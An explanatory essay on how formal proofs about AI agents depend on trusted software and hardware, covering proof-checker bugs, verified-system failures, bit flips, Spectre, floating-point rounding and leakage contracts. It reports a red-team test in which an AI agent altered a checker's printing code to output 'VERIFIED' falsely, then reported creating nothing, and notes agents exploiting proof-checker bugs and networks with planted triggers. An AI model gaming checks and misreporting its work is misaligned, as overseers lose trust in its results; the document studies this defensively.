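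Most of the code that must still be trusted is Python. It translates the policy for the core, passes on each call and then invokes the tool, but no theorem shows that it invokes the call the core approved. If the core approves a payment of 10 euros and a bug in the Python code orders one of 1,000, every theorem in the paper is still true. The guarantees also depend on the Lean compiler and runtime, and on each tool's description of its own effects. They assume that nobody modifies the core or the route from the core to the tools, which implicitly means trusting the operating system and the host. The barrier between the agent and the core depends on Python keeping track of its own objects, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this would not confine arbitrary Python code.

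### A log that an administrator can rewrite

PunkGo is meant to give people a reliable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Its author calls it a kernel, but it is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, states the assumptions beneath it unusually clearly:

- A1: the kernel's code correctly implements the protocol in the paper.
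- A2: the processor and storage work correctly.
- A3: the agent is untrusted and may produce any output at all.
- A4: nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash (a short fingerprint of a piece of data).

PunkGo keeps its log in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any old entry changes the root. Anyone who has kept the root can check that an entry is in the log by following one path through the tree, which takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

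The paper argues for five invariants: the log only grows; every action that passes the permission check and has enough budget appears in the log; the root always matches the log; no action outside an agent's permissions gets committed; and no budget falls below zero. The last is close to the bill-paying agent's invariant. In one test, an agent with a budget of 100 made six changes that each used 15, and PunkGo rejected the seventh because only 10 was left. The median action took 1.3 milliseconds or less, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second.

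These arguments are proof sketches about PunkGo's design, and no computer has checked them. The paper sometimes calls PunkGo a "verified kernel", but it only assumes, in A1, that the code follows the design. Zhang leaves a machine-checked proof of that to future work.

In another test, Zhang went around PunkGo and altered the third log entry directly in the database. The altered entry then failed its check against the original root, as it should. But the test relied on having the original root. An administrator can stop PunkGo, rewrite the log and compute a new tree in which everything matches. Zhang excludes this attacker, and says that a defence would need trusted hardware together with copies of the root kept elsewhere. The exclusion is fairly harmless on a personal computer, where the administrator is usually the person the log is for. On a rented machine the administrator is the host.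 (The VET framework, by contrast, is for checking an agent's output without trusting its host.)

A second gap, unrelated to the host, is that PunkGo's "completeness" invariant covers only the actions that agents submit. Agents carry out actions themselves and then report them to PunkGo. If an agent pays a bill over its own network connection and submits nothing, the log has no entry for the payment, and all five invariants still hold.

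### Checking the solver's answers

Program verifiers such as Dafny rely on another large piece of software, an automated solver (often Z3), to find proofs. The verifier translates a program and its specification into questions for the solver. For the bill-paying agent, a question might be whether there is a total and a bill for which the agent accepts the bill and the new total exceeds 100. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such numbers exist, the verifier accepts that part of the program.

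When a solver answers "satisfiable", it gives an example that anyone can check, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such example and is sometimes wrong. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) has AI agents build checkers that take the solver out of the trusted base. The solver must supply a certificate with its answer, and the answer counts only if a verified checker accepts the certificate.

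A small certificate shows why checking is so much easier than solving. Take four conditions on two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first is "x must be true; use 1 and 2". If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second is "contradiction; use 3 and 4". Since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 fails. The checker only has to follow these steps, though the solver may have searched for hours to find them.

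For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers. The first is in Isabelle, a proof assistant, with a proof that it accepts only valid certificates. The second is in Rust for speed, and the agents verified it with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus relies on the solver Z3, so this step could have made the results depend on trusting Z3 again. Philipp therefore had the checkers certify every answer Z3 gave during this verification. The agents also built a tool to check the last step of Verus's translation into solver questions.

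All 3,726 solver questions from 20 Rust packages passed. The packages were the three checkers and 17 of the project's own examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on other people's code. Certifying and validating the answers took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, about as long as the original Verus run. The two checkers for answer-set solvers, which handle a kind of logic program, accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs. Philipp's tests also found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, one of which accepted a "proof" consisting of a single unsupported step.

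Philipp then attacked the system with planted defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps. For example, a guard stopped agents from editing a frozen specification with their normal editing tools but let them change it with a shell command. One attacking agent altered the code that prints the verdict so that the checker could print "VERIFIED" after rejecting a proof. The agent then reported that it had created nothing. The altered checker still passed verification because the printing code was part of the trusted base. Philipp closed the gaps, but the guards still run under the agents' user account, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

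The "zero trust" method still requires quite a lot of trust. A person has to review 2,546 lines of Isabelle specification and 2,538 lines that restate it for Verus. The method also relies on the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, some parsers and the Verus front end. Philipp knows of three bugs in that front end that let a false theorem through. In those cases, the front end sends the solver the wrong query, and the checkers certify the solver's correct answer to it. The threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the build machine.

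Verifying the bill-paying agent this way would give its owner a better reason to believe M ⇒ S, but no better reason to believe M.

### The proof checker as one more layer

The program that checks a proof is also part of the trusted base. If C is the premise that this program accepts only valid proofs, an owner with a checked proof of M ⇒ S needs both C and M to conclude S.

C used to look like the safest premise, but it failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Lean's kernel, the core that checks every proof, had failed to check some of the arguments in certain nested definitions, as NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail* records. According to release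 notes from Lean (2026), the bug allowed a proof of any statement, even under comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both.

Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug only days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) notes that comparator was not vulnerable to it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The fault affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, including version 4.19, which Agenra's proofs use. Nothing suggests that those proofs depend on the fault, and people trying to write a valid proof are unlikely to exploit it by accident. But AI agents increasingly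 write the proofs, and an agent rewarded when the checker accepts a proof has a reason to look for such faults.

People disagree about how worrying this is. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like this. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers are responding mainly by investing in more testing, hardening and independent checkers.

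More checkers will help, but the Collatz case shows that a second checker, like the bill-paying agent's second copy of its total, guards better against accidents than against an adversary. An adversary can look for a different mistake in each checker and write one proof that exploits both.

Even so, C is much safer to assume than M. A proof is a file, so if somebody finds a bug in a checker, anyone can run the old proof through the repaired version and find out whether it was valid. M has to hold every time the agent runs. If the host changes the stored total, the money is lost, and rechecking the proof afterward will only confirm that the proof was valid.

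| Work | Proved | Distrusted | Trusted below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | The program obeys the host's safety policy | The program, its author and the author's compiler | The host's own machine, the code that computes the formula, and the proof checker |
| Moon and Varshney | A model of the framework obeys its policy, whatever actions the AI proposes | The AI model | Dafny, the parser for the AI's output, Python, the operating system and hardware; every effect must pass through the verified interface |
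| Shivakumar and colleagues | Admitted calls stay within their permissions and quotas; certain changes to permissions preserve old sequences of calls | The agent's choice of calls, and text from attackers | The Python code that runs the tools, the Lean compiler and runtime, the tools' declared effects, and the host |
| Zhang | Five invariants of the log and budgets, by proof sketch only | The agent | The PunkGo code (A1), the hardware (A2), the hash function (A4) and the administrator |
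| Philipp | Certified "unsatisfiable" and "optimal" answers are correct for the question as parsed | Solvers, certificates, and the AI agents that wrote the checkers | Isabelle's kernel, compilers, the front end of Verus, parsers, printing code, the operating system and hardware |

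## How real platforms depart from their models

The platform assumption M is false fairly often in practice, and for quite different reasons. Researchers have looked for bugs in verified software, cloud companies have looked for faulty processors in their own machines, and security researchers have attacked both.

### Bugs where proved code meets unproved code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that each keep copies of the same data on several computers. They read the code, duplicated and reordered network packets, and forced operating system calls to fail. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two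 were in specifications.

One of Verdi's bugs could have made the bill-paying agent overspend. When a Verdi server restarted, it read a saved snapshot of its earlier state. If the operating system could not open the file, perhaps because too many files were open, the server treated the snapshot as missing and continued without its earlier state. An agent with this bug that restarted after spending 90 euros would begin again from 0, and could spend 190 euros by midnight. The bug breaks the premise that the agent gets back the total it last stored.

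Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. In one, code generated from verified code crashed when it ran out of stack memory after another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not account for memory limits.

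The tool bugs were few but serious. IronFleet's build tool reported that a program had passed verification whenever the prover crashed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require its server to ignore duplicate requests, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. If an agent paid bills through a server with this feature disabled, a duplicate request could cause it to pay the same bill twice.

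The Csmith tests had already examined compilers in a similar way. As *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains, each random program had only one correct result, so any disagreement between compilers revealed a bug. Over three years the tests found more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled one small function so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. The bill-paying agent's safety depends on a similar comparison. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off, which is the usual advice for avoiding compiler bugs.

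CompCert's clean record applies to its development version. In earlier versions, Yang and colleagues found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end that processes the C program before the proved stages. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The compiler could therefore emit an instruction that no PowerPC chip can represent. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected these instructions, so no wrong program resulted. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

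### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which has verified parts of it. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that one version produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two Arm machines, an Apple computer and a server with an Ampere Altra processor. As Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts, libcrux used an unverified substitute on processors that lacked a special instruction for hashing, and the substitute passed its arguments wrongly. The advisory GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) lists the effects as corrupted hashes, incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Cryspen fixed the bug in the next release.

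The Ampere chip worked correctly but lacked an instruction that the developers' machines had, so their tests had never run the substitute for it.

Symbolic Software, a consultancy that sells cryptographic audits, published more bugs in Cryspen's libraries in February 2026 and accused the company of overstating what it had verified. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He admitted that he had introduced the hashing bug himself, but pointed out that it was in unverified code and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

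Bhargavan's better evidence was an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source, along with 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, users found bugs mostly in the connecting code, which is about one per cent of the output. For example, the code that handles the order in which a machine stores the bytes of a number failed on platforms the developers hadn't tested. Twice the developers found an error in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs. These errors are more worrying because they mean that proved code had been doing the wrong thing.

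Symbolic Software responded to Bhargavan's claim by reporting three errors in libcrux's verified part. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) also reported a wrong specification that undermined some proofs about signatures.

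For both ML-KEM specification errors, the running code was correct, so trying to prove that it matched the wrong specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant modules without checking them. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting a change. Symbolic Software found that the module with the false lemma was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default, and that no automated run in the repository turned on full checking. The project's documentation still listed that module as fully verified. The critics have the stronger case on this point, since anyone can read the settings.

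In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The blogger bshastry provides some evidence in libcrux's favour, having run about 10 million comparisons of its ML-KEM code with other implementations and found no differences.

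A further criticism is that the translation a prover checks can differ from the program customers run. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F*, a language for proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) shows that the Rust and F* versions can behave differently, for example when a number gets too big for its storage.

Suppose the bill-paying agent keeps its total in a single byte, which can hold at most 255. The proof about its payment routine requires that the total plus the bill never exceed 255, but an unverified part of the agent passes on a bill for 200 euros when the total is 90. In the F* model, the addition overflows and the program stops. In an ordinary release build of the Rust program, 290 wraps around to 34. Because 34 is under the limit, the agent pays, which brings the day's spending to 290 euros.

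Symbolic Software wrote five small programs to demonstrate such gaps, and three passed full verification despite them. The flaws were deliberate and were not found in libcrux. In the same post, Symbolic Software accepts that hax works as claimed on simple code whose loops run a fixed number of times. But one of the early February bugs was of the same kind. A message counter in another Cryspen library would have wrapped to zero in release builds after about 4.3 billion messages, and the encryption would then have reused numbers that must never repeat.

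### Whether verified code did better

None of these studies reported proved code violating the property it was proved to have. The bugs were in specifications, in descriptions of the layer below, in tools and in unverified code, and many were right at the boundary of the proved code.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that one mistake by the developer is enough to make an unverified program fail, while a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and another mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. libcrux's wrong specifications did not hide any mistakes in the code. However, skipping the check removes this protection.

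They also counted 555 bugs in a year of reports from four unverified distributed systems, 12 of them in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. They found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems, despite searching specifically for them during more than eight months of work. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the verified systems were research prototypes and the unverified ones were large products with many users and features. Even so, the result is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

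The compiler tests allow a fairer comparison, because Csmith gave every compiler the same kind of program. It found bugs in the optimising stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose optimising stages are verified. The result does not cover programs with strings or floating-point numbers, which Csmith did not generate.

It seems clear that verification improved the proved parts and left the remaining bugs in a much smaller area. The interface code that Fonseca and colleagues blame was usually a few hundred lines long, and a testing kit they built for it and for the verification tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how well the developers documented what they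 had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Processors that get sums wrong

Some processors get particular calculations wrong without reporting an error, because of a manufacturing defect or wear. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and better interfaces would not prevent it. In 2021 Google's engineers reported finding a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. A later study at Alibaba, covering more than a million processors, found about 3.6 faulty processors per 10,000.

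Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, reported in 2021 that one processor core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1 to the power 52 right. A program used such calculations to work out the sizes of files it was decompressing. It treated some files as empty and didn't write them, so data went missing from a database.

A fault like this defeats the simplest precautions. Suppose the agent with two copies of its total runs on a core that always adds 90 and 70 to get 0. Both copies will be 0, so they will match and the agent will pay. Repeating the calculation on the same core may repeat the mistake. An estimate that treats faults as independent can therefore greatly overstate reliability.

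AI training is especially exposed to silent data corruption because it uses so many processors for so long. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processors and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. It attributed six of them, or about one every nine days, to silent data corruption, but an unknown number of other cases may have gone unnoticed. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. The processors in this kind of training repeatedly combine and share their results, so a wrong number from one can spread to all the others.

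None of this counts in favour of unverified software, since a wrong sum damages a verified program and an unverified one alike.

### Bit flips an attacker can cause

Rowhammer is an attack in which repeatedly reading some memory cells flips bits in their neighbours. For years it was a problem for ordinary computer memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that it also works on a graphics processor with its own memory. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation model that customers can rent in the cloud. The attacker in their scenario is another customer who shares the graphics processor and has no special privileges, rather than the host.

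They then aimed single flips at five well-known networks that classify photographs. One well-placed flip cut the networks' average accuracy from about 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The most accurate network fell from 80 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

One bit can do this because of how computers store a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five bits for its exponent, which sets its size, and others for its digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and swamps all the others. Flips in the digit bits made almost no difference.

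The figures are for the worst of 50 attempts on each network, though on average eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all the accuracy. Lin and colleagues caused no harmful flips in networks with 32-bit weights, and no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, for reasons they couldn't determine. Their attack also assumed that error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, was off, as it was by default on the A6000. Turning it on stopped the attack but slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

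Error correction may not remain enough to protect graphics processors from attacks that flip bits in memory. According to *GPUThor* (2026), it was enough against all four earlier attacks because they flipped so few bits. *GPUThor* presents a stronger attack aimed at processors with error correction switched on. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two, but if more than two flip together, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value.

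For an agent, it matters a great deal which data the attacker reaches. Containment proofs such as Moon and Varshney's already allow the language model to propose anything, so they would still apply if a flip wrecked the model. But one of the earlier attacks, GPUBreach, altered the tables that control which program may use which part of the graphics processor's memory, and used them to gain control of the whole system. An attacker with that much control could change the framework itself. (Attacks by someone with physical access to isolated hardware belong with trusted hardware, in a later section.)

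### Leaks that the model leaves out

A processor can also follow its published description and still undermine a guarantee. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit a way that processors save time. When the result of a check isn't ready, the processor predicts it and carries on, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. A machine model that describes only registers and memory can leave out this behavior, because the discarded work leaves both unchanged.

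But the discarded work also affects the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. Another program can time its own reads to learn what is in the cache, and work out secrets from that. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre let one program extract secrets from another and affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Neither attack changes the victim's data.

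The theorem about the bill-paying agent would therefore still hold. The agent would add up its payments correctly and stay below 100 euros a day. But if another program on the machine learned the agent's bank password, it could order its own payments, which the agent's running total would not include. S limits only the agent's payments, so it would still be true even if the other program emptied the account. To protect against this, the owner needs a second specification about secrecy and a machine model detailed enough to support it.

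Even a rough rule about timing can be useful. In a talk at the OpenSSL Conference, Bhargavan described how libcrux's developers check that their source code never branches on secret values or divides them, because the time these operations take may reveal the secret. The check exposed KyberSlash, a timing leak also present in other widely used implementations of the same algorithm. According to Bhargavan's slides, the check does not prevent leaks introduced by the compiler or the processor's inner workings. Bhargavan describes the compiler problem as common in cryptographic libraries, where a developer carefully writes code without branches and the compiler puts them back in. For the processor, researchers have proposed contracts that state what it may leak, which the next section covers.

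### Neural networks and rounding

Some researchers verify neural networks directly, for example by proving that no tiny change to a certain photograph can alter how a network classifies it. These proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, because they use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

Suppose a network may approve a bill only when it is certain that the bill is genuine, and its designers have proved that a certain output is always positive. Say the output is

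(16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216) − 0.5.

Over the real numbers this is 0.5, so the property holds. The usual 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the bracket becomes 0, the output becomes −0.5 and the property fails. The output is 0.5 again in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit arithmetic if the computer subtracts the large number before adding the 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish theoretically sound verifiers, which are right about the network when it is computed over real numbers, from practically sound ones, which are right about every result the network can produce on the machine where it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and they know of no existing verifier that is practically sound in general.

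Verifiers take rounding into account, but their bounds can be wrong if the machine adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. A common method carries a lower and an upper bound through every step of the calculation and rounds both outwards, so that the true value stays between them. Suppose the calculation adds up 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts 2⁵³. In that order, 64-bit arithmetic gives exactly 512, so both bounds are 512. If the machine instead starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones singly, each addition rounds back to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

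Machines add numbers in different orders. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small cores and combines their partial results, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. Szász and colleagues planted hidden behaviour in a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that a particular precision or order of addition would trigger it. One version was right 98.11 per cent of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent of the time in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, was right 0.11 per cent of the time when it received one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten.

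The researchers tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. Every configuration missed the trigger based on precision and the hardest trigger based on order. All ten caught the easiest order trigger, and four caught the one of medium difficulty, a result the researchers attribute to luck. The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so its danger is more theoretical, but a sound verifier would still have had to find it.

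An attacker designed these networks to fail. Ordinary networks don't contain numbers chosen so that rounding will wipe out an important term. For most inputs, a tiny rounding difference won't change an ordinary network's answer, but it can for borderline ones. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and others in which reordering the additions was enough to make a network misclassify an input. The planted triggers matter most to buyers who don't trust their supplier, because the supplier can provide a valid proof with a network that misbehaves on the buyer's machine.

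Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that fixes the problem, and they expect that one covering every possible order of addition would need too much computation to be practical. The method of bounds works if the machine always adds in the same known order, with known precision and rounding, and the verifier follows that order exactly. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal places, could also work because its rounding errors have a known limit. Either way, the proof would apply to only one way of running the network, and anyone who changed the graphics processor, the library or the number of inputs per batch might have to verify it again.

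## Proofs that hold on every platform in a class

Someone who doesn't know exactly which platform an agent will run on may still know something about it. Perhaps at most one memory cell is unreliable, or the processor's timing reveals only which addresses a program reads. A fact like this picks out a class of platforms, C, and the designer can try to prove:

for every platform P in C, the agent running on P satisfies S.

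The platform assumption M then shrinks to the claim that the real platform belongs to C.

S must allow everything the agent might do on any member of C. Adding platforms to C can add behaviours but can't remove any, so a larger class can require a weaker S. Suppose the bill-paying agent keeps two copies of its total and always acts on the larger one.

If both memory cells work, the designer can prove the full specification, which is that the agent stays within 100 euros a day and pays every bill that fits. Suppose C also includes platforms where one of the two cells may change at any time, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent uses the larger copy, so if the bad copy drops, the agent uses the good one. If the bad copy rises, the agent refuses bills that it could have paid. The designer can therefore still prove that the agent stays within the spending limit, but not that it pays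 every bill that fits.

If both cells may change, the designer can't prove the daily limit either. The agent still refuses any bill above 100 euros, so the designer can prove a limit on single payments. If C includes platforms that can replace the agent's program, the designer can't prove any of these properties.

### Correct answers that leak secrets

Refinement preserves the spending limit because S applies to each behaviour separately, so removing behaviours can't cause a violation. This argument doesn't cover secrecy, which depends on comparing what happens when the secret changes.

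In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala describes a company email server that an employee asks for a list of messages. The specification lets the server return them in any order, so that it can use the order in which they are stored on disk. But a server could list the newest message first if the boss has received a takeover offer, and the oldest first otherwise. Either order is correct, so the server refines its specification even though it reveals to the employee whether the boss has received an offer. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so one reply could leak 21 bits of someone else's mail.

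The specification allows the same replies whatever the boss has received, so it seems to reveal nothing. But refinement allows the real server to drop some of those replies, and it can drop different ones depending on the secret. This matters for any proof over a class of platforms, because a loosely described class includes the platforms that exploit the looseness.

Forbidding all choice would require the specification of an email server to dictate the order of messages, and that of a compiler to dictate every instruction. Chlipala suggests a middle course, in which the specification defines a set of deterministic functions, each of them safe, and the system chooses one. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once". For the email server, the set could contain every rule that orders an employee's messages using only that employee's mailbox. This would allow sorting by date but exclude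 disk order if it depends on other people's mail.

The choice has to come before the secret. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, built the idea into a verified compiler, and one of their examples is a program that reads a username u and a passphrase s. It may leak u but not s, so they require that

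there is a function f such that, for every u and s, the leakage is f(u).

If the requirement were instead "for every s, there is a function f", the choice of f could depend on s. For the passphrase "tulip", f could be the function that always returns "tulip", so the program could leak the whole passphrase and still meet the requirement. For the same reason, a server that reads the boss's mail before choosing one of eight safe functions can reveal three bits through its choice.

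Chlipala calls the menu the closest thing he has so far to a reusable principle for AI alignment. He imagines a menu of functions that would produce very different factory designs but would all respect human rights. That menu would be far harder to write than one for sorting email, because nobody has a formal definition of respecting human rights.

### Properties that survive any attacking code

A designer can let C contain every piece of code that might run alongside the agent, instead of listing faults. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) calls such code a context. It describes each run by its trace, which is the sequence of events, such as payments, that occur in the run. A program robustly satisfies a property if, for every context K, every trace of the program combined with K has the property.

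Robust safety is the case where the property is a safety property, which means that any violation occurs within finitely many events. The spending limit is a safety property because it is violated as soon as a payment takes the day's total above 100 euros. "The agent eventually pays every valid bill" is not, because at any moment the agent might still pay later. An attacking context could order payments itself, so either the language must prevent that or the property must count only the agent's own payments.

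A program that is robustly safe in its source language can lose that property when compiled. Suppose the agent uses an untrusted library to read PDF bills. The source language prevents the library from accessing the agent's private variable `total`, but in machine code the library can write to any address, including the one that holds `total`. Ordinary compiler correctness doesn't rule this out, because it concerns complete programs with no attacker code linked in.

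Abate and colleagues therefore define robust safety preservation. If a program satisfies a safety property in every source-language context, the compiled program must satisfy it in every machine-code context. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition that doesn't involve safety properties. Every finite sequence of events that the compiled program can produce in some machine-code context must be one that the original program can produce in some source-language context. The PDF library breaks this condition, because no source-language context could make the agent pay out 160 euros in a day.

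They also define stronger criteria, which preserve more and need more protection:

| Criterion | What survives against every context | What needs protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Robust safety preservation | Properties that one finite run can violate, such as the spending limit | The program's data, from changes |
| Robust trace property preservation | All properties of single runs, including that something eventually happens | The program's data, from changes |
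| Robust hypersafety preservation | Properties that a finite set of finite runs can violate, such as the secrecy of a password | The program's data, from changes and from being read |
| Robust hyperproperty preservation | All properties of the program's whole set of runs | The program's data, from changes and from being read |
| Robust relational hyperproperty preservation | Relations between programs, for example that nobody can tell two of them apart | The program's data, and also its code from being read |

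A compiler can preserve every safety property and still let attackers read all the program's data. Suppose a machine-code context reads the agent's PIN, 4831, from memory and prints it. For safety, it is enough to find a source-language context that produces the same events, such as one that always prints "4831". Secrecy involves comparing runs, say one with the PIN 4831 and another with 2207. A single source-language context would have to print the right PIN in both runs, which it can't do without access to the PIN.

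Their analysis also explains what went wrong with the email server. Preserving all hyperproperties rules out refinement, because some of them require that certain behaviours remain possible. A compiler that preserved them all could not even replace arbitrary scheduling with one fixed schedule. But refinement does preserve a stricter form of secrecy, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, because removing runs can't create a pair that violates this rule. The email specification violates the strict form because it allows different orders for the same mailbox. Each function on Chlipala's menu satisfies the strict form.

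Research in this area long focused on full abstraction, which requires that if no source-language context can distinguish two programs, no machine-code context can either. Abate and colleagues show that full abstraction doesn't imply even robust safety preservation. They also prove that their strongest criterion is achievable, though only for a translation between two very simple languages.

On a real machine, the compiler would have to rely on separate address spaces, protected regions of memory or similar barriers. If the host can write to all of the agent's memory, it can carry out attacks that no source-language context could, and the criterion fails whatever the compiler does. "Every context" therefore means every context that the machine's protection can restrict.

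### Contracts about what a processor may leak

An instruction set does not specify timing, so the class of all processors that implement it correctly includes some that are vulnerable to Spectre, and no proof of secrecy can hold for the whole class. A leakage contract narrows the class by listing what an attacker might learn when the processor executes each instruction.

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, gave the idea a general definition. Running a program from a starting state produces a list of what the contract exposes, and also a list of what an attacker can observe on the hardware, such as the contents of the cache. The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program and every two starting states,

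same exposures under the contract ⇒ same observations on the hardware.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, analyzes a small processor whose division unit takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1 and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract that exposes the divisor is true of this processor, and so is a stronger contract that exposes only whether the divisor is one of those two values. A contract that exposes only the number being divided is false, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 take different times although the contract exposes the same value for both.

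The programmer is responsible for keeping secrets out of everything the contract exposes. If the program does this and the processor satisfies the contract, no secret reaches the attacker's observations. This is because changing a secret doesn't change what the contract exposes, so by the definition above it doesn't change the observations either.

The proof assumes nothing about the processor beyond the contract, so it holds for every processor that satisfies the contract. A contract that exposes more information is true of more processors, but it also restricts programmers more. A contract that exposes the inputs of every instruction is true of the division processor, but Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* that it is useless, because no program could compute with a secret without exposing it.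 A contract that exposes nothing would not restrict programmers, but no real processor could satisfy it, because a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0 will leak the bit on any sensible machine.

Cryptographers have long followed an informal contract called constant-time programming, in which secrets must not affect branches, memory addresses or the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a simple processor that executes instructions in order satisfies a version of this contract. Modern processors that guess which instructions come next and start running them early satisfy only a weaker contract, which also exposes the branches and addresses on wrongly guessed paths. Most of these proofs hold for any cache and any prediction method that fits the model, so the class is quite large, but they apply to mathematical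 models of processors, not actual chip designs.

Proofs about actual designs have followed, mostly for small open-source processors. Reineke lists three that the tool LeaVe has verified: DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex. Wang and colleagues built a tool that writes contracts automatically. It drafts a contract from test runs, searches for leaks that the draft misses, corrects it and then proves it. The tool did this for six open-source processors in less than 48 hours.

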